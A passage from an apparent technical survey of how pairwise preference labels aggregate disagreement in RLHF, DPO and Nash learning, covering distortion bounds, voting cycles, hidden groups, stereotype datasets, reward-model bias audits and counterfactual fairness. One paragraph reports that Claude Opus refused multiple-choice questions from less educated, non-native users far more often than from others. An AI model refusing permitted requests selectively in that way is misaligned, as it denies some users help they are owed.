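Less reliable choices would give a better result. With a choice sharpness of k = 5, people who slightly prefer A choose it only 62% of the time, and those who strongly prefer B choose A 1% of the time. A then wins about 38% of the labels, and the reward favours B. The noise makes the labels reflect how strongly people prefer each response, as it could for trade-offs between prompts. A regains its majority when k rises above about 16, so more careful annotators can produce a worse reward.

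Even at k = 5, the pooled reward differs from the average of people's individual rewards. The average reward difference, in Bradley–Terry units, is 5 × −0.30 = −1.5, but a 38% vote share gives a difference of only −0.5. The logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger, so a strong preference affects the vote share less than in proportion to its strength. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that a single policy should aim for the average reward across user types, and that learning this average requires extra information about the annotators.

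The correction from noise also assumes that everyone has the same choice sharpness. A loss of 0.9 at a sharpness of 5 produces the same votes as a loss of 0.1 at a sharpness of 45. If the 40% lost only 0.1 but chose more consistently than everyone else, switching to A would raise average utility by 0.02, and the labels would look the same.

### How much average utility the labels can hide

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad this can get. In their set-up, every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each possible answer to a prompt. Each user chooses between pairs of answers by the Bradley–Terry model, using their own utilities and a sharpness k that is the same for everyone. (The paper writes β for k.) The training method sees as many labels as it likes, but only one from each user. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can then guarantee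 a distortion, the worst-case ratio of best achievable to actual average utility, below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible answers. This is close to 1 when k is small and close to k/2 when k is large. If a user picks their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

The proof constructs a population whose labels don't distinguish between the answers. In a version with k = 5, just under 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special answer's supporters choose it 99% of the time, and its opponents reject it only 62% of the time, so it wins half its comparisons. Every other pair also splits evenly. No amount of data can show which answer is special, and a method that guesses will almost always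 pick one of the others. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.20, and each of the others has 0.08, a ratio of about 2.5.

If each user labels several pairs, a method could in principle find the special answer from patterns within each person's choices. But the bound still applies to any method, including RLHF, that avoids answers that lose to every alternative.

This bound does not grow with the number of answers, unlike the square-root bound for noiseless labels. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, the noise in their labels carries enough information about how strong their preferences are to prevent the worst failures.

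### Where RLHF and DPO can lose more

RLHF ranks answers by their Borda count, and Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can exceed the unavoidable minimum. Without a limit on divergence from the reference model, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about k and at most about k²/4 when k is large. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in k. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in their set-up, so it has the same bounds.

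The exponential case needs only three answers, called excellent, fair and niche. Take k = 5 again. For 97% of users, the excellent answer is worth 1, the fair one 0.2 and the niche one 0. The remaining 3% value the niche answer at 1 and the others at 0. Suppose almost every comparison in the dataset involves the excellent answer. The niche answer beats the excellent one 3.6% of the time, and the fair answer beats it 3.2% of the time, so the niche answer gets a higher reward than the fair one. The fair answer would beat the niche one 71% of the time, but the dataset contains hardly any comparisons between them.

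This matters when the policy can't give the excellent answer, for example because the reference model almost never produces it and the limit on divergence stops training from making it common. The policy then picks the niche answer over the remaining one, and average utility is 0.03 instead of 0.19. In a version with a much smaller minority and k = 10, this choice lowers average utility by a factor of about 500.

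A follow-up paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution of answers in the dataset and that of the reference model. When the two distributions match, a version of RLHF that clips the rewards has distortion proportional to k, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. When they differ, the distortion grows with the size of the mismatch. This result favours collecting labels on the reference model's own answers. DPO datasets often contain answers from other models, so they protect less against distortion.

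### Majorities that form a cycle

Some combinations of preferences don't fit any single reward. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with three people who rank three colours:

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Red | Green | Blue |
| Second | Blue | Red | Green |
| Third | Green | Blue | Red |

Two of the three people prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. No reward can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to score red above itself. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the colours equal rewards and so predicts an even split on every pair, although the real split is two to one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues add that random variation in training will probably leave one colour with a slightly higher reward, and the policy will then favour that colour for no good reason.

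*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that even with three annotators, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. But the cycle may not involve the best answers, and the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed departed only slightly from a single score.

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) avoids giving each answer a single score. Developers train a preference model that reads two answers together and predicts which one people would choose, so it can represent a cycle. They then seek a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy within the permitted distance of the reference model. This policy is the equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to have its answers preferred. In the colour example, the equilibrium gives each colour a third of the time.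 If one answer beats every rival by a majority, and a policy that always gives it is within the permitted distance, the equilibrium always gives that answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the method reproduces a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

Nash learning also attains the lowest distortion that Gölz and colleagues proved possible. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility, but it could still have a lower average utility if its votes came from people who care very little. When k = 5, a small advantage in utility gains vote share at a rate of at most 1.25 per unit of utility, and an advantage of a full unit gains 0.49. The Nash policy can therefore be worse by a factor of at most 1.25/0.49, or about 2.5, which equals the unavoidable minimum. This holds for any reference model and any choice of pairs to label. For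 RLHF, the proof has to compare the chosen answer and the best one through their results against other answers, so the factor applies twice and is squared.

Nash learning has an optimal worst case, but it isn't better in every case. In the back pain example, when nearly everyone votes reliably, A wins 60% of the labels, and both Nash learning and RLHF choose A. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that Nash learning is pessimistic because it optimizes against an adversarial opponent that a chatbot never meets. They also prove that Nash learning and RLHF nearly agree when the preferences are close to what a single reward can express. In that case, the first step of a natural training procedure for Nash learning gives an RLHF solution, and the second step makes most of the correction for cycles. Developers may therefore gain little from running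 many steps unless cycles are strong.

### Does ordinary RLHF already follow the majority?

RLHF can reject the majority's choice even without a cycle. In another example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two of five people rank red first, green second and blue last, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and blue wins 6 of its 10, so RLHF gives red the higher reward. If green were not an option, blue would win by three votes to two.

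The example shows that RLHF breaks a majority rule, but whether that is a failure depends on the goal. Red is the first or second choice of all five people, while two rank blue last. If the blue supporters like red almost as much as blue, red has the higher average utility.

Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF breaks this rule less often than theorists have suggested. In most datasets, only one annotator labels each pair, so every pair has a single winner and no minority vote. An answer's Borda count is then the number of rivals it beats, and ranking answers by that number is known as Copeland's rule. Xiao and colleagues prove that, with one annotator per pair, the reward model always ranks an answer first if it beats every other answer, and reproduces the full majority ranking whenever one exists. They suggest this explains why RLHF works well in practice despite failing many tests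 from voting theory.

However, the majority in this theorem is a majority of the collected labels, so with one annotator per pair, that annotator's choice counts as the majority. Suppose a developer sends each pair of colours to one of the five people at random. Red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, blue wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. RLHF would preserve any winner in the labels, but that winner is more likely to be red than blue, the colour most people prefer. Across many similar prompts, a network would also average these single votes, which brings back the Borda count.

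When several people label the same pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing their votes with one label for the majority's choice. Blue then beats both rivals, and the majority rule holds for any set of preferences. But this discards the minority's votes, which are the only evidence in binary labels of how strong a preference is. In the back pain example with near-certain choices, a 60% preference for the joke would look unanimous. Xiao and colleagues also find that RLHF fails a separate criterion they propose for fairness between subgroups.

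### Groups hidden in anonymous labels

Developers could account for disagreement if they knew which groups existed and what each one wanted. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that binary labels can't always reveal this if each annotator supplies only one, even with infinitely many annotators. In their model, a person's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Suppose half the population has some set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights. The two halves then have opposite preferences between any two answers, so the vote splits evenly whatever the weights are.

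Pooled labels from a population divided over length would thus look the same as those from one divided over humour, or one in which nobody cared. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) similarly argues that when annotators are forced to choose, anonymous binary labels can't separate lasting disagreement from arbitrary picks between answers that annotators consider equal or impossible to compare. A better estimation method wouldn't help, because the information is missing from the data.

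Asking each person to choose the best of three answers solves the problem in theory. Suppose half the annotators like long answers and half like short ones. For the first group, the rewards of a short, a medium and a long answer are −2, 0 and 2, and for the second group they are reversed. Every pair splits 50–50. But in a three-way choice, the medium answer wins only 12% of the time and the short and long answers win 44% each, whereas each would win a third of the time if nobody cared about length.

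Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 econometrics theorem. Given infinitely many people, one choice per person from three or more options is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that rewards are linear in known features, that the features vary enough, that the answers a person sees don't depend on that person's preferences, and that the distribution of weights doesn't have extremely heavy tails. Three-way choices would also expose the special answer in the k = 5 example above, because it would win about 38% of its three-way contests, although it wins exactly half of its two-way ones.

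In an experiment with simulated annotators, three-way choices helped less than the theory might suggest. Chidambaram and colleagues created three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and gave each simulated user one choice between phrases. They then used EM-DPO, which alternates between estimating each user's type and training a separate policy for each type. The table shows how often the best policy for each personality ranked that personality's preferences correctly:

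| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices improved accuracy for the opposed personalities, as the theorem predicts, but most of the gap to the accuracy with known types remained. Some of the improvement may come from each choice giving more information, since it shows that one response is preferred to two others instead of one.

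Another solution is to record who gave each label. One person's binary labels on enough varied comparisons determine that person's weights without data from anyone else. However, the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features, so a reward model with many features would need a very large number from each person.

### Choosing answers for several groups

Once developers know the groups, they still have to decide how to trade one group's interests off against another's. The back pain example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose developers know both groups' utilities exactly and there is no KL penalty. Each row gives the change in utility compared with always giving answer B:

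| Rule | How often users get A | The 60% | The 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 100% | +0.10 | −0.90 | −0.30 |
| Maximise average utility | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimise the largest regret | 10% | +0.01 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| Maximise the lowest utility | 40% | +0.04 | −0.36 | −0.12 |
| Give each group its own policy | 60% | +0.10 | 0 | +0.06 |

*MaxMin-RLHF* uses the fourth rule. It fits a separate reward to each group's labels and trains one policy to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest, after subtracting the KL penalty. The result in the table assumes that B is worth 0.5 to the majority and 0.9 to the minority, which makes the majority the worse-off group at first. If B were worth 0.9 to both, the rule would never give A. The labels would be the same in both cases, because adding a constant to all of one group's rewards doesn't change its choices.

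Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, acknowledge this and restrict the form of the reward so that groups can be compared. The restriction makes the mathematics well defined but provides no evidence about which group is worse off. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest *regret*, the reward a group loses by not having its own best policy. Regret is a difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. It still depends on choice sharpness, since a group that chooses more consistently will seem to have more at stake. Minimising the largest regret also ignores group size, so it would give A 10% of the time even if the minority made up 4% of users.

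On survey questions answered by simulated users from four countries, the regret method lowered the largest regret from 3.18 with ordinary DPO to 1.73. With the simulated personalities, the method lowered it from 4.14 to 3.44.

In practice, MaxMin-RLHF also relies on poor reward estimates for small groups, because they supply few labels. Mukherjee and colleagues showed this with film reviews, where the majority preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred concise ones. The minority's scores came close to the majority's only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data. Their method learns features from everyone's labels and fits only the weights on those features separately for each group. Its estimates improve as the whole dataset grows, and it raised win rates over MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20%. The advantage depends on the groups having some traits in common.

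Separating preferences can help even when annotators make no mistakes. In a controlled, noise-free experiment, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) compared standard RLHF with a version that learns each set of preferences separately. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Averaging alone can therefore harm some groups. The experiment doesn't show how large the harm is in real datasets, where groups probably agree on many pairs.

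Only the approach in the last row of the table improves average utility, and it requires information about which group a user belongs to. If the groups don't overlap, developers can run Nash learning on each one. But a user may be young, an expert and a parent, and can receive only one answer. With ten traits, treating every combination as its own group would require up to 1,024 policies. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid this by keeping one policy per group and blending the policies of all the groups a user belongs to. Their method, GLHF, updates the policies and their blending weights after each comparison.

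They prove that GLHF, using one comparison per user, limits each group's distortion to the level that Gölz and colleagues proved optimal for a whole population. The number of comparisons it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users. If the members of a group share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1, so the guarantee is strongest when the groups predict preferences.

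Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with GLHF, 1.28 with Nash learning on the whole population, and 1.12 when a coffee was chosen at random. Nash learning raised average utility overall but lowered it for several groups. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people of different ages and backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" GLHF scored 1.07 and Nash learning 1.36. Both tests used a handful of fixed options, and neither involved training a language model.

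The coffee groups were defined partly by age, gender and whether people had children. A chatbot that used the same groups might give men and women different answers to the same question, which could be unfair even if it raised average utility.

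## Whether labels can teach a model to avoid stereotypes

A binary label can convey some fairness judgements well. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their grandmother has bought a laptop. Answer A is "What does she plan to use it for?" and answer B is "Be warned, she will never work out how to turn it on." If developers ask which answer is less stereotyped, an annotator can choose A without seeing any other prompt. It is harder to tell whether the chatbot would have given the same answer about a grandfather, because that requires comparing answers to two different prompts.

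### How developers build stereotype pairs

In *BiasFilter*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with 3,000 prompts that mention someone's religion, gender, age or race. They turned each into a text to continue and a conversation to answer. Five language models responded to these 6,000 versions, and GPT-4 scored each of the 30,000 answers for stereotyping. For each version, the answer with the lowest score became the winner and the one with the highest became the loser. GPT-4 then scored both again. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points, and human annotators checked those, which left 4,195 pairs.

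The minimum difference makes it more likely that one answer in each pair is really less stereotyped than the other. It also removes prompts on which all five models did equally well or equally badly. The preferred answer is only the least stereotyped of five, so it may still contain a stereotype.

### What training on these pairs has achieved

Ahmed Allam's BiasDPO (2024), an early attempt, trained models with DPO on 1,145 questions about race, gender and religion, each with a favourable and an unfavourable answer. Allam got the best results from a variant of DPO that limits how far the implicit rewards of the two answers can move apart.

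Cheng and colleagues later compared BiasDPO with their own method on 800 prompts, covering two tasks and four kinds of bias, with GPT-4 scoring the answers. BiasDPO reduced stereotyping in all eight combinations of task and bias for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but increased it in five of the eight for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

BiasFilter uses its pairs to filter the chatbot's output instead of changing its parameters. The researchers trained a separate model on the pairs with DPO and used its implicit reward to score text. While the chatbot writes, the system generates several continuations, scores them every 128 tokens, and keeps the ones with the highest rewards. This reduced stereotyping in all eight combinations for Llama 3, though by very little for age in conversations (from 19.4 to 19.1). It also worked with GPT-4o, whose parameters the researchers couldn't change.

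However, GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so some of the improvement may reflect how GPT-4 classifies stereotypes. The changes were smaller and less consistent when measured by a separate classifier, which scores how favourably a text portrays a group. Llama 3's score rose from 0.39 to 0.41 when it continued texts about gender, but fell from 0.47 to 0.45 for texts about race.

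Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *BiasGRPO*, used language models to expand Allam's dataset to 10,000 entries and added about 11,000 from other sources. They then trained Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, separately with DPO, PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). DPO used fixed pairs of answers, while PPO and GRPO used the model's own answers, which a small reward model scored for bias. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

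| Measure | Before training | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of open-ended text (lower is better) | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| Declined to guess when the text gave no answer | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |

GRPO did best on both measures, but its score on the second, a test from the BBQ benchmark, is still poor, since random guessing among the three options would score 33%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, all three methods lowered its BBQ score. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training algorithm, because DPO learned from pairs and GRPO from the reward model's scores.

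A further test varied the number of answers that GRPO samples per prompt. GRPO divides each answer's distance from the average score by the spread of the group's scores. With two answers, it therefore reinforces the better one equally strongly whether the scores are 0.4 and 0.5 or 0.1 and 0.9, so the size of the difference is lost, as it is in a binary label. The BBQ score was 27.8% with two answers per prompt, 31.2% with four and 37.8% with eight. Larger groups preserve the relative sizes of the differences, but they also give the model more answers to learn from, and either could explain the gain.

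### When the annotators are biased

Stereotype pairs can help only if the people or models that label them recognise stereotypes. Ordinary preference labels can instead make a model more biased. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) signed each answer with a first name that suggested a gender and a race, and simulated annotators with an average bias of about 1 in log-odds towards women's names. An annotator with a bias of exactly 1 would choose a woman's name 73% of the time if the answers were otherwise equal. A small Qwen model signed with a woman's name 50% of the time before preference training and 96% of the time after DPO.

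Their method adds a bias term for each annotator to the DPO loss, so that this term, rather than the policy, accounts for the name's effect on votes. This brought the rate back down to about 55%. But developers have to specify the attribute in advance and decide that it is irrelevant. Ferrara and colleagues prove that developers can't use votes to distinguish a bias that all annotators share from a real difference in quality.

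### Opposite biases that cancel out

Reward models trained on ordinary preferences could therefore have learned either to avoid stereotypes or to favour them. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested this by auditing 16 dedicated reward models and 11 policies, using the policies' implicit rewards as scores.

Their main test used 2,123 items from StereoSet, a collection of short contexts with several possible continuations. For "My professor is a Hispanic man", the stereotypical continuation is "He came here illegally" and the anti-stereotypical one is "He is a legal citizen". The table shows how often five leading reward models gave the stereotype the higher score, converted from the log-odds in the study:

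| Reward model | All | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 51% | 64% | 58% | 43% | 40% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 54% | 67% | 61% | 46% | 46% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 53% | 63% | 61% | 44% | 44% |
| InternLM2-7B | 41% | 52% | 48% | 33% | 33% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 55% | 64% | 60% | 50% | 42% |

Skywork preferred stereotypes about gender and profession but preferred the alternatives to those about race and religion, so its overall rate was close to neutral, at 51%. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes, 12 favoured occupational ones, and none significantly favoured the reverse. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven the alternative. The figures for religion are less certain because they come from only 78 items, and InternLM2's was the only rate that differed significantly from 50%.

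Even a true 50% would be a strange target for some of these items. A reward model that scores "He came here illegally" higher half the time has no overall leaning, but it hasn't learned to avoid the stereotype. The other sentence in the pair isn't ideal either, since it still mentions the professor's immigration status.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also checked whether models that rank higher on RewardBench were better at avoiding stereotypes. Across 24 models, the rank correlation was 0.56 for race, 0.52 for religion and −0.37 for gender. The gender correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and it was negative because the DPO-trained policies, which tended to rank lower, had little preference either way. It therefore doesn't show that improving a reward model makes it more sexist. Among the 13 dedicated reward models with a benchmark score, the correlation for gender was 0.18, which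 is also consistent with no relationship.

The positive correlation for race disappears when models are compared only with others built on the same family of base models. Some families both rank higher and avoid racial stereotypes more, so the benchmark score mostly reflects which family a model belongs to. This makes it hard to tell how much of the pattern comes from preference labels and how much from pretraining.

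A second test of gender bias gave different results. It compared sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as ones in which a technician tells a customer that "he" or "she" could pay with cash. ArmoRM chose the two pronouns almost equally often, although it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes in the table. Both findings can be right, because a model that prefers "he" for surgeons and "she" for nurses could still choose each pronoun half the time.

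### Avoiding the stereotype or ignoring the question

A model could also avoid stereotypes by preferring any other text, even if it is irrelevant. To test this, Ghazaryan and Dönmez paired each stereotypical continuation with an unrelated sentence, such as "The knee was bruised" for the professor. Four of the five leading models preferred the stereotypical continuation 87–95% of the time. InternLM2, which avoided stereotypes most, preferred the irrelevant sentence 56% of the time. Across the 16 dedicated reward models, those that avoided stereotypes more also tended to prefer irrelevant sentences more often (a correlation of 0.63).

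The prompt's format caused some of this. The original test gave the model a context with no instruction. When the researchers added a request to continue the text with one sentence, InternLM2 chose the irrelevant sentence only 13% of the time. It also began to favour stereotypes slightly, choosing them over the alternatives 55% of the time, up from 41%. The other four models' overall rates of choosing stereotypes changed little, though ArmoRM's fell from 54% to just under 50%. Each clear preference about gender, profession or race kept the same direction, but 13–23% of individual choices changed.

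The format mattered even more in a test of everyday moral judgement. The highest-ranked reward model, INF-ORM-70B, scored the morally acceptable action higher in 39% of pairs when each action appeared as the reply to a fixed yes-or-no question. When the prompt was instead a request for an acceptable action, it did so in 99.6% of pairs. A low score can therefore result from the way the task was posed rather than from the reward model having learned the wrong values.

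### Judging one at a time or side by side

Another possible drawback of pairwise labelling is that putting two people or groups side by side could itself change the judgement. Two studies from 2026 tested this in language models.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African-American Vernacular English and one in Standard American English. The models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. They tended to give the African-American version worse scores even when they rated each tweet separately, and rating both together generally widened the gap. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised difference grew by 52% on average. In one side-by-side example, a model rated tweets containing "He is upstairs right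 now" and "He up stairs right now" as equally intelligent, but scored the first 2 and the second 5 for incoherence.

In other versions of Llama, rating tweets side by side did not consistently widen the gap when the prompt didn't name the dialects. The main Llama model refused to rate about 40% of the tweets shown separately but only 11% of the pairs, so its two sets of ratings cover partly different tweets.

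Kondapally and colleagues then trained this Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores when it rated them separately. This did not reliably make the model fairer when it rated them side by side, where the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, found a larger effect on a wider range of tests. They asked models either a yes-or-no question about one person ("Should the school hire Mary?") or a choice between two people ("Who should be hired, Mary or James?"). They asked the second kind in both orders so that a preference for the first option would cancel out. On one test, the models judged which of two statements was more unusual. Llama 3.1 70B leaned towards calling the anti-stereotypical statement unusual by about 13 percentage points when it judged the statements separately and by 75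 points when it had to choose between them.

Part of the increase comes from forcing the model to choose. A model that rates Mary and James equally suitable can answer yes for both, which shows no bias. If it has to pick one, even a tiny leaning towards James can decide every case.

Most models favoured women when asked who should receive some benefit, and they overwhelmingly chose men when asked who had probably written a toxic sentence, so their choices weren't always stereotypical or unfavourable to women. Asking the models to reason step by step usually made their preferences stronger. On the test of unusual statements, OpenAI's open-weight 120-billion-parameter model had a 77-point preference with written reasoning and almost none without it. This may matter for generative reward models, which also write out a judgement before choosing, but the study did not test any.

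Neither study tested human annotators. A person who sees Mary and James side by side may notice the risk of bias and correct for it, or may choose based on a slight leaning. The results apply more directly to developers who use language models as annotators. Those developers could follow BiasFilter's procedure, in which GPT-4 scores each answer separately before the answers are paired.

### When a pair needs context or a third answer

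A pair of answers best teaches a model to avoid stereotypes when one answer adds a stereotype that the question doesn't call for, as in the laptop example. Reward models can already identify many clear cases. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's test, the five leading models picked the safe answer over the discriminatory one 76–86% of the time.

Other judgements depend on facts in the prompt. Suppose a user shares a story in which a grandmother and her grandson both try to set up a printer, then asks who had trouble. If the story says the grandmother gave up after an hour, naming her is correct. A model trained only on pairs in which the stereotypical answer loses would learn to get this wrong, so the dataset should also include pairs in which that answer wins because the facts support it. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that when the text contained enough information to answer, models chose correctly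 and the difference between separate and side-by-side questions was no longer significant.

If the story doesn't say who had trouble, naming either person is wrong. Annotators could label "the grandson" as the less stereotyped answer, but that would teach the model to make a different unsupported guess. A tie wouldn't help either, because it doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are bad.

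Developers can solve this by adding a third answer, "The story doesn't say", and pairing it with each name. Suppose the reference model gives all three answers equally often, and training on the labels makes the third answer's reward 2 higher than the others. With β = 1, the best policy gives the third answer 79% of the time. Binary labels are enough here, as long as someone includes the right answer among the options. Reddy and colleagues included 999 entries based on such unanswerable questions.

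Models don't always use a neutral option when they are given one. In the side-by-side tests by Marcuzzi and colleagues, models chose it 80–99.7% of the time on BBQ, but at most 20% of the time on StereoSet. When they picked a person or statement instead, their choices were often still skewed, so the researchers warn against treating frequent abstention as proof of fairness. Abstention still limits the harm, since a model that declines to guess in 99.5% of cases can show bias in at most 0.5% of its answers.

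Sometimes neither answer is wrong, and the bias appears only in how often the model gives each one. For example, a story about a technician can use "he" or "she". If annotators split evenly, the best policy keeps the reference model's probabilities, so a model that wrote "he" 80% of the time would still do so. With β = 1, 80% of annotators would have to choose "she" to bring the rate of "he" down to 50%, even though neither version of the story is better. Ferrara and colleagues instead let developers set a target rate and adjust the policy to meet it, but developers can't learn from the votes what the target should be.

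## Whether labels can teach equal treatment of different users

A chatbot can avoid stereotypes in everything it writes and still give some users worse advice than others. Suppose two people ask how to fix a dripping tap. Their prompts are identical, except that one user mentions being a man and the other mentions being a woman. The table shows the two answers that annotators compared for each user, with each answer's usefulness out of 10:

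| User | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Man | A complete repair guide (9) | A guide that forgets to turn off the water (6) |
| Woman | Tips on finding a good plumber (5) | A suggestion to ask a neighbour (2) |

Both labels are correct, since the annotators chose the more useful answer each time. A model that learns them perfectly will give the man an answer worth 9 and the woman an answer worth 5. The data don't show that the woman would have been better off with the repair guide, because nobody compared it with the tips about plumbers. An ordinary label compares two answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't record whether answers to two different prompts treat users equally.

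Including the repair guide among the woman's answers would help, but the model might still give it to the two users at different rates. Suppose the reference model gives the guide to 80% of men and 40% of women, and gives everyone else the tips about plumbers. If 88% of annotators prefer the guide for both users and β is 1, the best policy gives it to 97% of men and 83% of women. The labels for the two users are identical, but a gap of 14 percentage points remains because the KL penalty preserves part of the reference model's gap.

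Real chatbots have shown gaps of this kind. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all answered less accurately when the biography described someone with less education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude Opus declined to answer less educated, non-native speakers nearly 11% of the time, compared with about 4% without a biography. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences contributed, but they did not test this, and all three models are now old.

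### What equal treatment means

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave an influential definition for systems that make predictions about people. Let a be a person's value of a protected attribute such as race, x the other facts that the system observes about them, and y any possible prediction. Write Ŷ_a for the prediction the system would make if the attribute had the value a. The prediction is *counterfactually fair* if, for every person with attribute a and every other possible value a′,

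$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

The left side describes the prediction for the person as they are, and the right side the prediction for the same person if they had belonged to another group, including any changes this would have caused in the other facts about them.

A system can ignore the attribute and still violate this definition. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also tend to buy red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars, without looking at race, still charges some customers more than it would have if they had belonged to another race.

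*Demographic parity* is a purely statistical alternative that requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) shows that a system can satisfy parity without being counterfactually fair. For example, suppose half of the men and half of the women receive the repair guide, but everyone who receives it would have been refused it if they had been of the other gender.

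A developer can test a chatbot by changing the attribute in the prompt and comparing the two answers. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines *counterfactual invariance* as answering both versions with similar advice, assumptions, supporting information and tone, though names and pronouns can differ. This test is simpler than the causal definition but narrower, because a user from another group might have asked a different question or written it in a different style.

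### How a reward model scores the two prompts

Demir and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, built 2,582 counterfactual prompt pairs. Of these, 1,636 differ only in race (black or white) and 946 only in gender (female or male). One language model wrote the pairs and another sorted them into three classes, following a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts:

| Class | Pairs | What the two answers should do | Example |
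|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Differ, because the attribute matters | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

The class records whether the attribute should matter, which preference labels leave out. The researchers acknowledge that people could dispute some of these decisions.

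They then used the invariant pairs to test Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that learned from pairwise preferences. They sampled answers to both versions of each prompt, kept the answers that contained no demographic words to swap, and scored each answer under both versions:

| Reward under the white or male prompt, minus reward under the black or female prompt | Race | Gender |
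|---|---|---|
| All answers | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Answers written for white or male users | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Answers written for black or female users | +0.153 | +0.088 |
| Share of comparisons in which the white or male prompt scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |

Each answer was identical under the two prompts, so the differences come entirely from the prompts. Most of the difference is an average shift of about 0.24, which has no effect on training because GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. This shift acts like the constant per prompt that pairwise labels leave undetermined.

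The remaining difference can affect training. Answers gained more from the male prompt if the model had written them for a man (0.379 versus 0.088). Half of that difference, about 0.15, is the average bonus an answer receives under the prompt it was written for. The bonus for race is about 0.09. GRPO would cancel the bonus too if it were the same for every answer to a prompt, but the researchers interpret it as a preference for content tailored to the group, and some answers are more tailored than others.

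This preference is weak. If the reward model scored an answer written for a man and one written for a woman equally under the female prompt, switching to the male prompt would put the answer written for the man ahead by 0.29 on average. That corresponds to a predicted preference of 57% for that answer.

### Reinforcement learning can widen the gap

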